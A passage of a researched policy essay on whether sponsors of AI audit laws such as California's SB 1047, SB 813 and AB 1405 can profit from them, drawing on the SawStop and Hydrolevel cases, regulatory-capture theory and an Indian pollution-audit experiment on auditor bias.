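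The effect of Hendrycks' stake on the text is therefore unknown. Comparing the published versions cannot reveal it, though drafts, emails or testimony from Wiener's staff might. The legislature passed the bill a month after the controversy without adding any rule on who could own an auditor.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. No developer ever had to buy an audit or a test because of the bill, so neither Hendrycks nor Gray Swan profited from its requirements.

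Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large systems even for basic functions, without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The message does not mention audits, Hendrycks, Gray Swan or conflicts of interest.

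Astral Codex Ten dismissed these reasons and suspected that Newsom had given in to wealthy technology investors. Even this speculative account does not suggest that the dispute over Gray Swan played a part. Newsom may have known about the dispute, but his written objections would have applied to the bill no matter who sponsored it.

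## How can a sponsor profit from an audit requirement?

The most obvious way for a sponsor to profit from an audit law is to own a firm that sells audits, but a sponsor can also profit through tools, standards, investments and later jobs. Some of these don't require any connection between the sponsor and the auditor. The gain depends mainly on how many companies need an audit and how few firms are allowed to provide one. Legislators and regulators decide both, often with the sponsor's advice.

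### Six routes

A sponsor with a stake in a certifier can share in its profits when the law makes developers buy audits and the certifier wins some of the contracts. The sponsor may profit much earlier by selling shares, since investors could pay more for them as soon as they expect the bill to pass.

A firm can sell tools or advice that help developers pass audits someone else conducts. It might write a developer's safety framework or, as critics alleged of Gray Swan, sell testing software. Independence rules may push a sponsor's affiliate towards this business. California's AB 1405 bars a firm that designs a developer's controls from auditing them, but the act's conduct rules apply to auditors, not to firms that only consult.

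A sponsor that owns an audit standard can charge for copies, training or the use of a patented method. If a law names one standard, every developer may have to pay its owner, whichever certifier the developer hires. SB 813 reduces this risk by letting each applicant propose its own methods. A privately owned standard could still become unavoidable if the state accepted no other in practice.

A sponsor could profit by shaping the criteria for designating auditors. Suppose its affiliate has tested AI models for three years and the affiliate's rivals for only one. A rule requiring three years' experience would sound like a sensible test of competence, but it would give the affiliate the whole market until a rival qualified. A legislator without technical staff might not notice this effect.

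**Sharing a funder or investor.** A donor might pay for the campaign while also owning part of a certifier, so the law would raise the value of the donor's shares. The sponsor would earn nothing and might not know about the investment. The link is weaker if a foundation gives grants to both a campaign group and a non-profit evaluator, because the foundation does not receive the evaluator's fees, though it may still hope that those fees will replace its grants.

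A person who helps draft the law may profit by joining a certifier two years later. Disclosure forms from the time of the bill would not show this interest, because the person had at most a hope of the job then. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which the economist Bruce Yandle wrote while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, describes a similar incentive among public officials. It argues that lawyers and economists will tend to bring cases against an industry if doing so can raise their lifetime earnings. But a later job is weak evidence of a motive when few people have the skills a certifier needs.

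### Influence, reputation and grants

A sponsor can also benefit without selling anything. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the US Supreme Court said that a non-profit engineering society gained prestige, influence and the satisfaction of helping its profession by writing safety codes, in addition to fees for publications and services.

In the same way, Fathom could gain standing from California's adoption of the IVO model without owning any part of an IVO. A group that gets a law passed may also attract larger grants, which could pay for more staff or higher salaries. These are real interests, but almost every campaign group has them, so treating them as a sponsor conflict would mean accusing everyone who campaigns successfully.

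A group's reputation as the author of an audit law might later help an affiliate win contracts, and anyone who owns an organization applying for designation can profit from influence over the designation criteria.

### What could a stake be worth?

The figures in this example are invented. A law requires eight developers to each buy one audit a year at $2 million, so the market is worth $16 million a year. One certifier has 25% of that market, or $4 million in revenue, and keeps 20% of its revenue, or $800,000, as profit. A co-founder of the law's sponsor owns 30% of the certifier, so the co-founder's share of the profit is $240,000 a year.

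Written as a formula, the yearly gain is:

developers × audits per year × price × market share × profit margin × ownership stake

Each row below changes the original example in the way described and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Co-founder's yearly gain |
|---|---|
| None | $240,000 |
| The co-founder owns 60% of the certifier | $480,000 |
| Each developer needs two audits a year | $480,000 |
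| The state designates only this certifier | $960,000 |
| The law covers 40 developers | $1,200,000 |
| The state designates only this certifier, which raises its price to $3 million | $3,360,000 |

The last figure is so high because exclusivity raises both the price and the certifier's market share. An audit that sells for $2 million at a 20% margin costs $1.6 million to perform. At $3 million, the profit on each audit more than triples, from $400,000 to $1.4 million, and the certifier sells all eight. SB 813 limits IVOs to "reasonable market rates", but that limit would mean little if there were only one seller.

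Buying more shares can raise a sponsor's gain only up to full ownership, which would earn a co-founder $800,000 a year in the original example. That is less than a 30% owner would earn after sole designation. The number of developers who need audits has no such limit, although smaller developers would probably pay less and a larger market would attract more competitors. The clauses on who needs an audit, how often, and who may perform it are therefore the most worth checking for a sponsor's influence.

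The yearly figures also understate the possible gain for someone who plans to sell their stake. If buyers valued the certifier at ten times its yearly profit, the 30% stake would be worth $2.4 million under open competition and $9.6 million under sole designation at the original price.

### Stigler, and the bootleggers and Baptists

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) offers a general theory of how industries gain from regulation. It begins with the state's power to help or hurt any industry by prohibiting, compelling, and taking or giving money. In the passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), Stigler argues that "as a rule" an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", though he accepts that a government may also force regulation on an unwilling industry. People now call this idea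 "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in the article.

Audit laws fit Stigler's theory imperfectly. AI developers are the regulated industry, but they pay for the audits, and the firms that would gain are certifiers. When the bill is introduced, certifiers may be too few and too small to spend much on lobbying. The theory may apply better a few years later, once the law has created established auditors whose income depends on it.

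Lobbying also costs money and may fail. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Peltzman formalized Stigler's argument and found that the costs of using the political process limit how much the winning group gains. If the bill in the example had a one-in-four chance of passing, the co-founder's expected gain would be only $60,000 a year, before subtracting the cost of the campaign.

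Yandle's theory explains how a small commercial group can win anyway. Baptists supported laws that closed bars on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the closures removed their competition for a day. Both groups gained, and regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer. According to Yandle, such ventures succeed most often where the law addresses "an overarching public concern."

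The bootleggers did not need to deceive the Baptists or even speak to them. In an AI audit law, sincere safety campaigners could be the Baptists and certifiers the bootleggers, though certifiers gain because the law brings them customers, whereas the bootleggers gained because a law closed their rivals. In a sponsor conflict, unlike in Yandle's story, one organisation or even one person has both roles, and someone who believes in audits and owns an audit firm may not know which motive is stronger.

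Yandle later called his theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and one important limit is that it can explain why a law has supporters but not whether the law is any good. Closing bars on Sundays may have reduced drunkenness no matter how much the bootleggers earned.

### SawStop: a safety rule and its inventor's patents

In 1999, Stephen Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, invented a system that stops a table saw when its blade touches skin. The blade carries a small electrical signal, which changes when a hand touches it. A brake then jams a block of aluminium into the blade within five milliseconds, so the user usually gets a small cut instead of losing a finger.

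Gass first tried to license the system to saw manufacturers. Most thought it cost too much and feared liability if it failed, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*, whose author owns a SawStop saw. Gass and his colleagues then began selling saws through their own company, SawStop. In April 2003, he and others associated with the company asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such protection on table saws. Woodworking Network reports that he also gave over $40,000 to the campaigns of California legislators to try to get a similar state law, which did not pass.

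CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) describes a proposed federal rule that would have required any saw to cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that approached the blade at one metre per second. The proposal did not name Gass's system. The agency estimated that the rule would prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year and produce net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. The cheapest saws would have more than doubled in price, to at least $400.

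Manufacturers and others objected that the rule would create a monopoly, because they knew of no other effective system they could use without a licence. The CPSC replied that any technology could meet the test and that a three-year delay would give competitors time to develop their own. It cited another system, made by the Felder Group, which detects a hand before it reaches the blade. But in 2017 SawStop had already won an order barring Bosch from importing a rival saw, after the US International Trade Commission found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents.

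The CPSC left royalties out of its cost estimate, which is standard practice because a royalty moves money from one party to another without using up resources. This omission makes cost-benefit analysis a poor test for a sponsor conflict, since a rule can pass easily even if one company collects most of the money. The CPSC also had no authority to license patents or control prices.

Commissioner Peter Feldman pressed this point in a letter to SawStop's founder, Gass, and its new owner, the German company TTS. Feldman (2023) wrote that Gass had obtained more than 100 patents by 2016 and that nobody had committed to license them on fair terms. TTS had said in 2019 that it would not work out a licence structure while the effort seemed likely to be futile, but would be happy to discuss wider use that did not unduly harm SawStop's interests. Feldman took this as a sign that TTS would try to exploit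 a monopoly.

In February 2024, SawStop (2024) promised to give one patent, number 9,724,840, to the public on the day the rule took effect. Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said that opponents had called this patent their main obstacle. He also told the CPSC that the company had a right to profit from its innovation (Pro Tool Reviews, *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public*) and denied that it was a "gatekeeper".

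Three months later, SawStop sued Felder, the company whose technology the CPSC had cited as a possible alternative, over three other patents. Feldman and Dziak (2024) alleged in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* that the lawsuit showed SawStop intended to control the market. A patent owner may sue to protect a valid patent whatever its political aims, but the lawsuit weakened Howard's assurance that SawStop's other patents posed no obstacle.

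The CPSC dropped the rule in August 2025, when Feldman was its acting chairman, and the Federal Register (2025) published the formal withdrawal that September. Since the rule never took effect, SawStop did not have to give up the patent. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* lists reduced competition among the agency's general reasons for withdrawing several rules at once. SawStop's stake therefore gave opponents an argument against a rule that could have prevented thousands of serious injuries. If SawStop had unconditionally promised fair licences in 2003, it would have removed much of that argument.

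### Hydrolevel: a standards body and its volunteers

A person can also use a safety standard against a competitor after governments have adopted it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes industry codes, including a boiler code that 46 US states had adopted by 1982. Part of it covered devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low, because an overheated boiler can explode.

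McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971, a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from it with a device that included a time delay. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other company officials met with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and they planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay met the code.

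James and Hardin helped write the question so that it would get a negative answer, and ASME's staff then sent it to Hardin to answer. His reply warned that a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. That need not happen, because a manufacturer could allow for the delay by placing the device higher. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

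ASME told Hydrolevel in 1972 that the code did not prohibit delays, but customers remained wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated and decided that its officials had acted properly. It never discovered James's part in the letter, which became public when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sold its assets for salvage value before its lawsuit came to trial.

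The U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law because Hardin had appeared to act with its authority. Justice Blackmun argued that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse, and that excusing ASME when it was unaware of the abuse would encourage it not to look. Justice Powell, dissenting with two others, objected that ASME had gained nothing from the fraud and that its volunteers answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. He feared the decision could cripple non-profit groups.

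The states had already adopted the code and customers trusted ASME's reading of it, so James and Hardin did not have to change any law. An IVO's owner could try something similar by sitting on a working group that advises the state on whether a rival's testing method is good enough. The profit would go to the owner's firm and would not appear in the accounts of the body giving the advice.

### Can a campaigner profit and still be right?

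People who understand a danger often try to address it in more than one way. An engineer who has spent years studying how AI models fail may publish warnings, support a law and start a company that tests models. Asking her to choose between supporting the law and running the company would deprive either the legislature or the market of one of the few people who know the subject. Her company may also make the law more realistic by showing that a remedy is possible.

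SawStop is a good example of this argument. Gass offered his invention to the industry before he asked for a rule, and he helped prove that a saw could stop in time. Adler (2017), in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard*, defended the proposal on the evidence about injuries and costs. The cost of treating a severed finger does not depend on who owns the patent. The Consumer Federation of America (2024), in the role of Yandle's Baptists, supported the rule for similar reasons.

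The manufacturers who opposed the table-saw rule also had money at stake. Adler writes that the safety organisation UL spent almost five years developing a test for the technology, and that industry participants voted it down each time. Both sides had a private interest in the outcome, so such an interest does not by itself make a position wrong.

Standards bodies also need people with a stake in their standards. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), which discusses the Hydrolevel case, considers their participation ethical and valuable if the committee balances competing interests and everyone discloses their own and acts in good faith. The Supreme Court likewise distinguished Hydrolevel from a case in which someone interprets a code in good faith and has reasonable safety grounds for that interpretation.

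This reply refutes the claim that a sponsor's stake discredits a law, but it does not show that every clause is sound. A law may rightly require audits but wrongly let only one firm perform them. Someone with a stake in that firm may sincerely believe that no other firm is good enough, and expertise makes such a belief more persuasive but no more likely to be impartial.

### Telling a good rule from a profitable one

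Whether the rule is justified is a separate question from whether the private interest shaped it, and each needs its own evidence. The best evidence on whether the rule is justified comes from people who gain nothing either way. If independent researchers find that audits reveal dangers developers missed, the case for a law stands even if its sponsor owns an audit firm. The case is much weaker if the only estimates of the benefit come from the firm.

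Drafts and correspondence could help with the second question. An investigator would look for a clause that helped the sponsor's affiliate, find out who asked for it, and check whether it had a safety purpose that a more open clause would not have served as well. In the three-year experience example, a sponsor might have test results showing that newer firms miss serious flaws. The rule would look worse if the sponsor had first suggested two years and raised it to three after a two-year-old competitor appeared.

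Outsiders can also learn about a sponsor's motives from how it responds to less profitable alternatives. A sponsor that accepts free public testing tools, several competing certifiers or an open standard gives up income for the sake of the law, while one that resists all of them, without evidence that they would work less well, gives outsiders reason for suspicion. The SawStop record is mixed. Gass's early attempts to license his system suggest that he wanted others to use it, but the later refusal to set licence terms and the lawsuit against Felder suggest that the company also wanted to keep its advantage.

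The Hydrolevel record is much clearer because James and Hardin concealed their part in drafting the question, and the answer was technically wrong in a way that helped James's employer. Most cases will lack such evidence. James's role emerged only because a Senate subcommittee questioned him, after ASME's own inquiry had not uncovered it.

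## Who promoted California's 2026 audit laws, and what do they gain?

The non-profit Fathom sponsored SB 813, while Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 without an outside sponsor. Nothing on Fathom's website, in its press releases or in the legislature's analyses shows that Fathom owns a certifier or plans to become one. But Fathom works closely with several groups that could apply to be independent verification organisations (IVOs), and it does not name its donors. Auditors, accountants and AI developers also stood to gain.

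### Fathom and its donors

Fathom (2024) announced its launch in July 2024, promising to turn the public's hopes and fears about AI into "a practical roadmap for action". In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, it says it spent two years developing the IVO model. When the legislature passed SB 813 in August 2026, Fathom (2026) announced the success of the "Fathom-sponsored" bill.

On its website, Fathom describes itself as a charity "funded by philanthropists" that accepts no donations from corporations, including the leading AI developers. It does not name the philanthropists. If Fathom keeps to this policy, no AI company or auditing firm funded the SB 813 campaign through donations.

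The policy does not rule out two other kinds of interest. A donor may personally own shares in an auditing firm, which nobody outside Fathom can check without the donors' names. Fathom could also charge certifiers fees, since a fee is not a donation. Its staff list includes a Vice President of AI Assurance Provider Services and a Director of Member Services, so it apparently offers something to certifiers and has members of some kind. If it charged certifiers for membership, its income could grow with the market that SB 813 is meant to encourage. The job titles do not show that it charges anyone, and it may well provide these services free.

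Some of the answers could be in public filings. A US charity's tax return lists its larger grants to other organisations and its senior officers' pay, but a charity like Fathom can usually leave its donors' names out of the public copy. California's lobbying reports show what an organisation spends on influencing bills, but not what its officers own.

It is also unclear whether Fathom would seek designation itself. In *Approach*, it writes that it has begun "building and scaling" a system of IVOs, which could mean running an IVO or helping others to start them. The rest of the page suggests the second, since Fathom describes working with evaluation providers and the organisations that would hire them. Its model is also supposed to separate the builder of an AI system from the tester and the standard-setter. Fathom would strain that principle if it helped to shape the criteria for IVOs and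 then applied to be one, but it has not publicly ruled this out the way Gray Swan ruled out compliance audits during the SB 1047 dispute.

Fathom gains influence, as any successful campaign group does. California's example may help Fathom in Ohio and Virginia, which it lists among the states with similar bills.

### The organisations Fathom works with

Several of the organisations in Fathom's *Partnerships* could plausibly become IVOs. BABL AI audits and certifies AI systems, and Eticas has worked in AI assurance since 2012. Armilla AI sells AI insurance together with testing. Transluce and Humane Intelligence work on evaluations. Fathom does not say whether it pays these partners, they pay it, or neither pays the other.

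A partnership does not by itself give Fathom a share of the partner's revenue. If BABL AI became an IVO and earned $1 million from its first assessments, Fathom would receive nothing unless the two had a separate agreement. A group designing an audit system would naturally talk to auditors, who know how long an audit takes and what access it requires. The partners could still have influenced the design in their own favour, for instance by persuading Fathom that their way of testing models was the only serious one. The published versions of SB 813 show no sign of this and let each applicant propose its own methods.

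Fathom is reportedly a donor to AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage founded to promote outside audits of the most advanced AI models. According to a summary of the *Fortune* article *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million, which would pay 14 staff for two years. Its other listed donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up.

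In this case Fathom is the donor. A donor to a non-profit owns no part of it and has no claim on its income, so the gift would not let Fathom profit from audits. A large enough gift would make AVERI an affiliate of Fathom, SB 813's sponsor, but the summary does not give the amount. AVERI's stated aim is for third parties to audit AI companies, which suggests that it wants others to do most of the auditing. If AVERI did apply to be an IVO, the state would have good reason to ask about the gift.

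The AI Underwriting Company has a more direct commercial interest, because an insurer can price its policies better if the systems it covers have been audited. Donating to the same institute doesn't mean Fathom shares that interest, since the two donors may have no other connection. Fathom's policy on corporate money doesn't cover the company's gift, because it applies only to donations Fathom receives, not to those its grantees receive.

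Fathom has also organised certifiers and their allies politically. In December 2025, a coalition and working group it had assembled briefed Congress on AI assurance. In its account of the *Congressional Briefing*, Fathom argues that assurance providers would benefit from a marketplace that connects them to customers, much as a trade association for auditors might. About six months later, two members of Congress released the draft Great American AI Act, which would make IVO checks compulsory. The briefing may have contributed to the draft, although the idea was already well known from SB 813.

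The federal draft would be worth far more to certifiers than the California law, since SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire them. Fathom acknowledges in *Approach* that "legislation is necessary to fully catalyze this market." Certifiers could expect to make money from that market, but the available evidence suggests that Fathom is pursuing it as a policy goal.

### Gillian Hadfield and the state's expert group

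Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed much of the theory of licensed private regulators that the IVO model is based on. Fathom (2025) announced in October 2025 that she had joined as a senior adviser. In February 2026 she gave the opening speech at a Fathom workshop in Paris on how IVOs should work. Fathom describes the workshop in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*.

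California then appointed her to a four-person expert group under Newsom's executive order of September 2026. The order asked for advice on strengthening the state's AI laws. It also raised the possibility of placing IVOs inside the leading AI companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. When the governor released the resulting recommendations on 18 November, Fathom (2026) said they reflected many of its own.

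An adviser to the sponsor of SB 813 therefore helped advise the state on how to apply and extend that law. Fathom does not say whether it pays her, but if it does, she counts as an affiliate of the sponsor. This is at least an apparent conflict of interest, because the state would reasonably expect her to advise it impartially, and an outsider could reasonably wonder whether she felt some loyalty to Fathom's programme. Neither Fathom's announcement nor its staff list connects her with the ownership of any certifier, so this is not evidence of a financial interest in auditing.

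The recommendations match Fathom's views, but that is weak evidence that Fathom used Hadfield to obtain them. She was known for supporting licensed private regulators before she became Fathom's senior adviser, so she would probably have given the state similar advice without the title. The group also had three other members. Fathom has an incentive to describe any favourable report as a reflection of its work. It also advertised her appointment under her Fathom title, so the connection was public.

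It is harder to tell whether the state heard enough from people who doubted the IVO model. Panel members without financial conflicts can still favor an approach they have spent years defending, and one committed supporter makes up a quarter of a four-member panel.

### A small circle of supporters

Fathom also has links, through other people, to earlier campaigns and to organisations that have praised its work. Its president, Bri Treece, was formerly chief operations officer of the Center for AI Safety and founded the Center's Action Fund, according to CSIS's *A Deep Dive Into IVOs with Fathom's Bri Treece*. The Action Fund later co-sponsored SB 1047, California's first frontier audit bill, and Fathom, which Treece co-founded, sponsored the next one. Her career shows a continuing interest in AI policy, but it does not connect Fathom to Gray Swan, and her former job at the Center does not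 give her a stake in anyone's audits.

CSIS, the Washington think tank that interviewed Treece for its podcast, is one of Fathom's partners. Fathom's "affiliate members" include the director of CSIS's AI centre and the founding director of a RAND centre that Fathom chose for its research network in 2024. Fathom does not say whether it pays these members. CSIS's interest in the IVO model may be sincere, but it does not count as an independent endorsement.

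The same caution applies to an open letter supporting SB 813 that Fathom published in April 2025. Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) names four of the signatories: Sam Hammond, Kay Firth-Butterfield, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Fathom now lists Bengio and Firth-Butterfield as affiliate members, and Firth-Butterfield runs an advisory firm that is also a Fathom partner. Both may have joined because they already liked the idea, and Hinton, who also signed, is not on the list.

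Some supporters also used wording similar to Fathom's. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the state would set outcomes for "safety, privacy, security, and accuracy" and independent, accredited experts would verify them. Fathom's *Approach* lists the same four outcomes in the same order and assigns the checking to "independent, accredited evaluators". Sponsors commonly give allies material for their letters, so the similarity suggests coordination. It does not show whether Omidyar Network donates to Fathom.

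### AB 1405 and the auditors who wanted it

The Assembly committee's April 2025 analysis describes AB 1405 as author-sponsored. The bill's author, Bauer-Kahan, chaired that committee, so its staff were assessing their own chair's bill. They wrote that the bill "legitimizes the growing market of AI auditors" and named three firms in that market: Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL AI. They attributed the existence of such firms largely to New York City's law on hiring software.

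BABL AI's chief executive testified for AB 1405. The firm had already benefited from New York's audit mandate, as one of the three busiest auditors there, and it also sells consulting and training. A public register could bring it customers and make it look more official. If other states copied the rules, an established auditor might meet them more easily than a new competitor.

The rules would also burden BABL AI, since the bill as it then stood required auditors to pay a fee, publish their procedures, and accept limits on taking jobs with clients. A careful auditor would have more reason to want such rules than one that cuts corners, because customers cannot easily tell good audits from bad ones and may buy the cheapest. The law could therefore benefit BABL AI by improving the market, and the company's testimony is as consistent with that motive as with a wish for more business.

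AB 1405 did not require anyone to buy an audit, but when the committee analysed it in April 2025, three other pending bills would have required audits, two of them by Bauer-Kahan. One of the three dealt with automated decisions about people and the other two with companion chatbots. If all three had passed with their audit clauses, registered auditors would have gained a steady supply of customers. By July 2026, Newsom had vetoed one and signed another without its audit clause, while the third was still waiting for a vote.

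Neither the April nor the July 2025 analysis lists BABL AI among AB 1405's registered supporters. The July analysis lists only Oakland Privacy, TechEquity Action and Transparency Coalition.ai. A reader who relied on these lists would conclude that no auditor had campaigned for the bill, but the lists mainly show who wrote to a committee and can omit others who tried to influence it.

Oakland Privacy openly made the market argument in a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes. The group argued that companies would soon need auditors under other rules and that new markets draw people in to fill the gap, so the state might as well help. Oakland Privacy sells no audits, so its support suggests that someone with nothing to gain could find the auditors' case persuasive.

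### The industry's objections

The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed AB 1405. In the letter where they called the AI audit field "virtually non-existent", they wanted auditors to be certified professionals who followed clear standards, kept their clients' secrets and faced consequences for misconduct. They also objected to the bill's protection for employees who report wrongdoing by auditors, arguing that federal and state laws already covered those employees. The Business Software Alliance opposed audit requirements for private companies more generally and preferred impact assessments, which companies usually carry out themselves.

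The demand for certified professionals was reasonable, and the final laws partly meet it. But the demand also favours licensed accountants over laboratories that test AI models and may have no professional certificates. AB 1405, as signed, exempts licensed accountants from its independence rules.

The July 2026 amendments to SB 813 also favoured accountants. They would have given a seat on the planned standards commission to a practising accountant with experience of AI assurance, instead of the president of the state's accountancy board. That accountant could easily have worked for a firm that sold AI audits while voting on the standards for them. The committee agreed to align the criteria with existing professional audit standards as far as practicable. It attributed these changes to "stakeholder feedback" without naming the stakeholders, and its list of supporters includes no accounting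 body. The legislature later dropped the commission.

Who supported and opposed SB 813 changed a good deal during 2026. In January, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses recorded only Fathom and 21 individuals in favour. Nine organisations opposed the bill, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Consumer Attorneys of California, as well as business groups. At that point, the bill would have let private IVOs certify AI models to standards they set themselves.

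By July, SB 813 called for a state commission to write the standards. Nine other organisations had joined Fathom in support, including Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Eticas, the auditing firm that is also Fathom's partner. The consumer and digital rights groups were no longer listed as opponents. Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, asked for the legislature to appoint some of the commission's members, and SB 813's author agreed. Two of January's opponents, TechEquity Action and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, had supported AB 1405 in 2025, so they evidently objected to the powers SB 813 gave private certifiers rather than to audits.

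The Chamber of Commerce still opposed SB 813 unless the legislature amended it. It argued that the commission's seven members could not know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It also warned that the commission's standards might become binding in practice without the public notice and comment that state regulations normally require. TechNet, a technology trade association, feared that companies would face conflicting rules in California, Ohio and Connecticut.

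The Chamber opposed the bill for its own reasons, but its second point also identified a real safeguard against sponsor conflicts. When an agency must publish a draft rule and answer comments, a rival certifier can object to a clause that would exclude it. If the agency settles the clause in an informal working group instead, the rival may learn of it too late to object.

### Letting auditors advise on their own rules

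The July version of SB 813 required the commission to consult outside groups "as appropriate", where previously it had only been allowed to. The groups included accountants, other AI auditors, IVOs, AI developers, universities, consumer and labour organisations, and standards bodies. The signed act gave the commission's work to the Government Operations Agency, which may also consult auditors about the criteria that will decide which of them become IVOs.

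There is a strong practical case for this. If the agency wanted every IVO to repeat a developer's most important safety tests, an experienced evaluator could warn that one test takes three months and needs equipment only the developer has. Without that advice, the agency might write a rule that nobody could follow, or one that a developer could satisfy with a trivial test. Officials who have never audited an AI company are unlikely to see such problems.

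The same evaluator might also recommend a minimum staff of 20 because it employs 25. Consulting several kinds of organisation makes such self-serving advice easier to notice, since a smaller auditor would probably object and a consumer group could ask what the rule was for. The words "as appropriate" don't guarantee this range of views, because the agency decides whom to consult and could comply after speaking mainly to the largest firms.

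No IVOs will exist until the agency has applied its first set of criteria, so organisations can influence the rules as IVOs only when the agency later revises them. By then a few designated organisations may know more about the scheme than the officials who run it, and each will have an interest in how hard it is for newcomers to qualify. Fathom will be able to take part both when the agency sets the first criteria and when it revises them, directly or through the certifiers it works with.

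### What AI developers may gain

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill that requires large developers, probably including themselves, to hire an auditor every year. Neither appears on the July 2026 list of SB 813's supporters. Companies do not often support laws that would make them pay for outside scrutiny, so their support for the Illinois bill needs some explanation.

An audit may help a developer sell its products. A hospital that cannot test a model's safety itself may prefer a supplier with a clean report. In *Approach*, Fathom promises that verified products will gain a market advantage and "legal certainty". The signed SB 813 offers much less certainty than Fathom's original plan, but a company defending a lawsuit would still prefer to have an audit.

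Mandatory audits can also protect a developer that spends heavily on safety tests from a rival that skips them and can therefore release its models sooner. The Senate Judiciary Committee made this argument in 2025, writing that mandatory audits make competition fairer and discourage companies from skimping on safety. Companies that already do most of what an auditor would check gain the most, because the law adds little to their costs and more to their competitors'.

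The Illinois law does not fit well with the more cynical reading that large developers want rules that small ones cannot afford. It exempts any company with revenue of $500 million or less, so a start-up would pay nothing until it was far too large for the price of an audit to ruin it.

Anthropic's own proposals are also hard to explain as an attempt to get an easy certificate. In 2024 it wanted government, industry and academics to develop a testing system gradually, but by June 2026 it was calling for compulsory tests. Under its framework, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models. They would then publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the company's main conclusions and whether its redactions were justified. They would generally be free to criticise the developer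 in public, as long as they protected confidential information. Illinois gives its auditors no comparable right, and a company that only wanted protection in court would have little reason to propose one.

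## Does it bias an audit when the audited company pays?

Payment by the audited company probably did bias audits in a large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. After researchers changed how the auditors got their work and pay, false reports fell by about 80%. METR, a leading evaluator of AI models, accepts no fees from developers, but it needs their permission to do its work. One of its staff told California senators that this creates pressure to stay on good terms with developers.

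### How a company can influence its auditor

Suppose a developer needs its first yearly audit and asks three firms for offers. It can read their earlier reports and prefer the firm that wrote the mildest ones. It then negotiates the fee, which may be too low for the firm to repeat any of the developer's tests. During the audit, the developer influences which employees the auditors meet and how quickly they get documents. Afterwards, it decides whether to hire the firm again.

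A flat fee removes the most obvious incentive for leniency, a bonus for a good result, but the auditor still has a reason to keep the client happy. If an auditor charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep the client for another four years, a harsh report puts $8 million at risk even though this year's fee is safe. The bans on contingent fees in Illinois and in SB 813 do not remove that incentive.

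An auditor can protect its contract without lying, by accepting a weak explanation for a missing test or spending most of its time on parts of the company where it expects no trouble. Outsiders would struggle to notice this because they rarely have a second measurement to compare with the auditor's.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required yearly audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits each plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules already contained several safeguards. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

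*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the paper estimates that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up figures.

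The experiment ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers placed 233 of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool of money raised for the study.
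- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the average fee stayed the same but each auditor's pay depended on accuracy. The half whose figures came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

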